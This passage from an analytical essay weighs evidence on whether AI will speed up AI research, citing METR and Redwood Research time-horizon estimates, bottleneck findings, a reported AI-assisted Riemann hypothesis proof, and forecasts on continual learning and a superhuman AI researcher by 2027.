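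AI could find ideas faster by trying more of them. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, making ten times as many attempts in the same time cuts the average wait to a tenth. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In late November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, it would be strong evidence that AI can help find very hard ideas when a program can check the result.

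Checking a new way of training AI takes longer, because someone has to run the experiment, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If the AI also can't tell which attempts are promising, a tenfold increase in attempts mostly gives people or computers ten times as much to test. Agents showed this weakness in Kirgis and colleagues' research trial. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

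AI already handles some kinds of work much better than others. Redwood Research estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. The estimate's author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is only a third to a half as long as on METR's. The horizon on the easily checked tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times longer than on ordinary company work, so a measured gain in coding may be a poor guide to r₂.

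METR also looked directly for bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, training computation, computation for experiments or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is useful evidence about those four factors, but METR isn't confident in it because its understanding of several bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic provided more detail. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so other researchers can't check it for bottlenecks that METR missed.

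A superhuman AI researcher could take over the search for ideas, which helps explain why the group sees a substantial chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will follow before 2028. But people have to build that researcher first, with only weaker AI to help them solve the problems in the way. Continual learning may be one of those problems. In replies to readers about the December model, published by AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo guessed that researchers would mostly solve it by January 2029 or 2030, shortly before AGI, while some Anthropic employees expected a satisfactory solution in 2026. For a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, either researchers must solve continual learning at least a year sooner than he guessed, or AI must be able to take over research without it.
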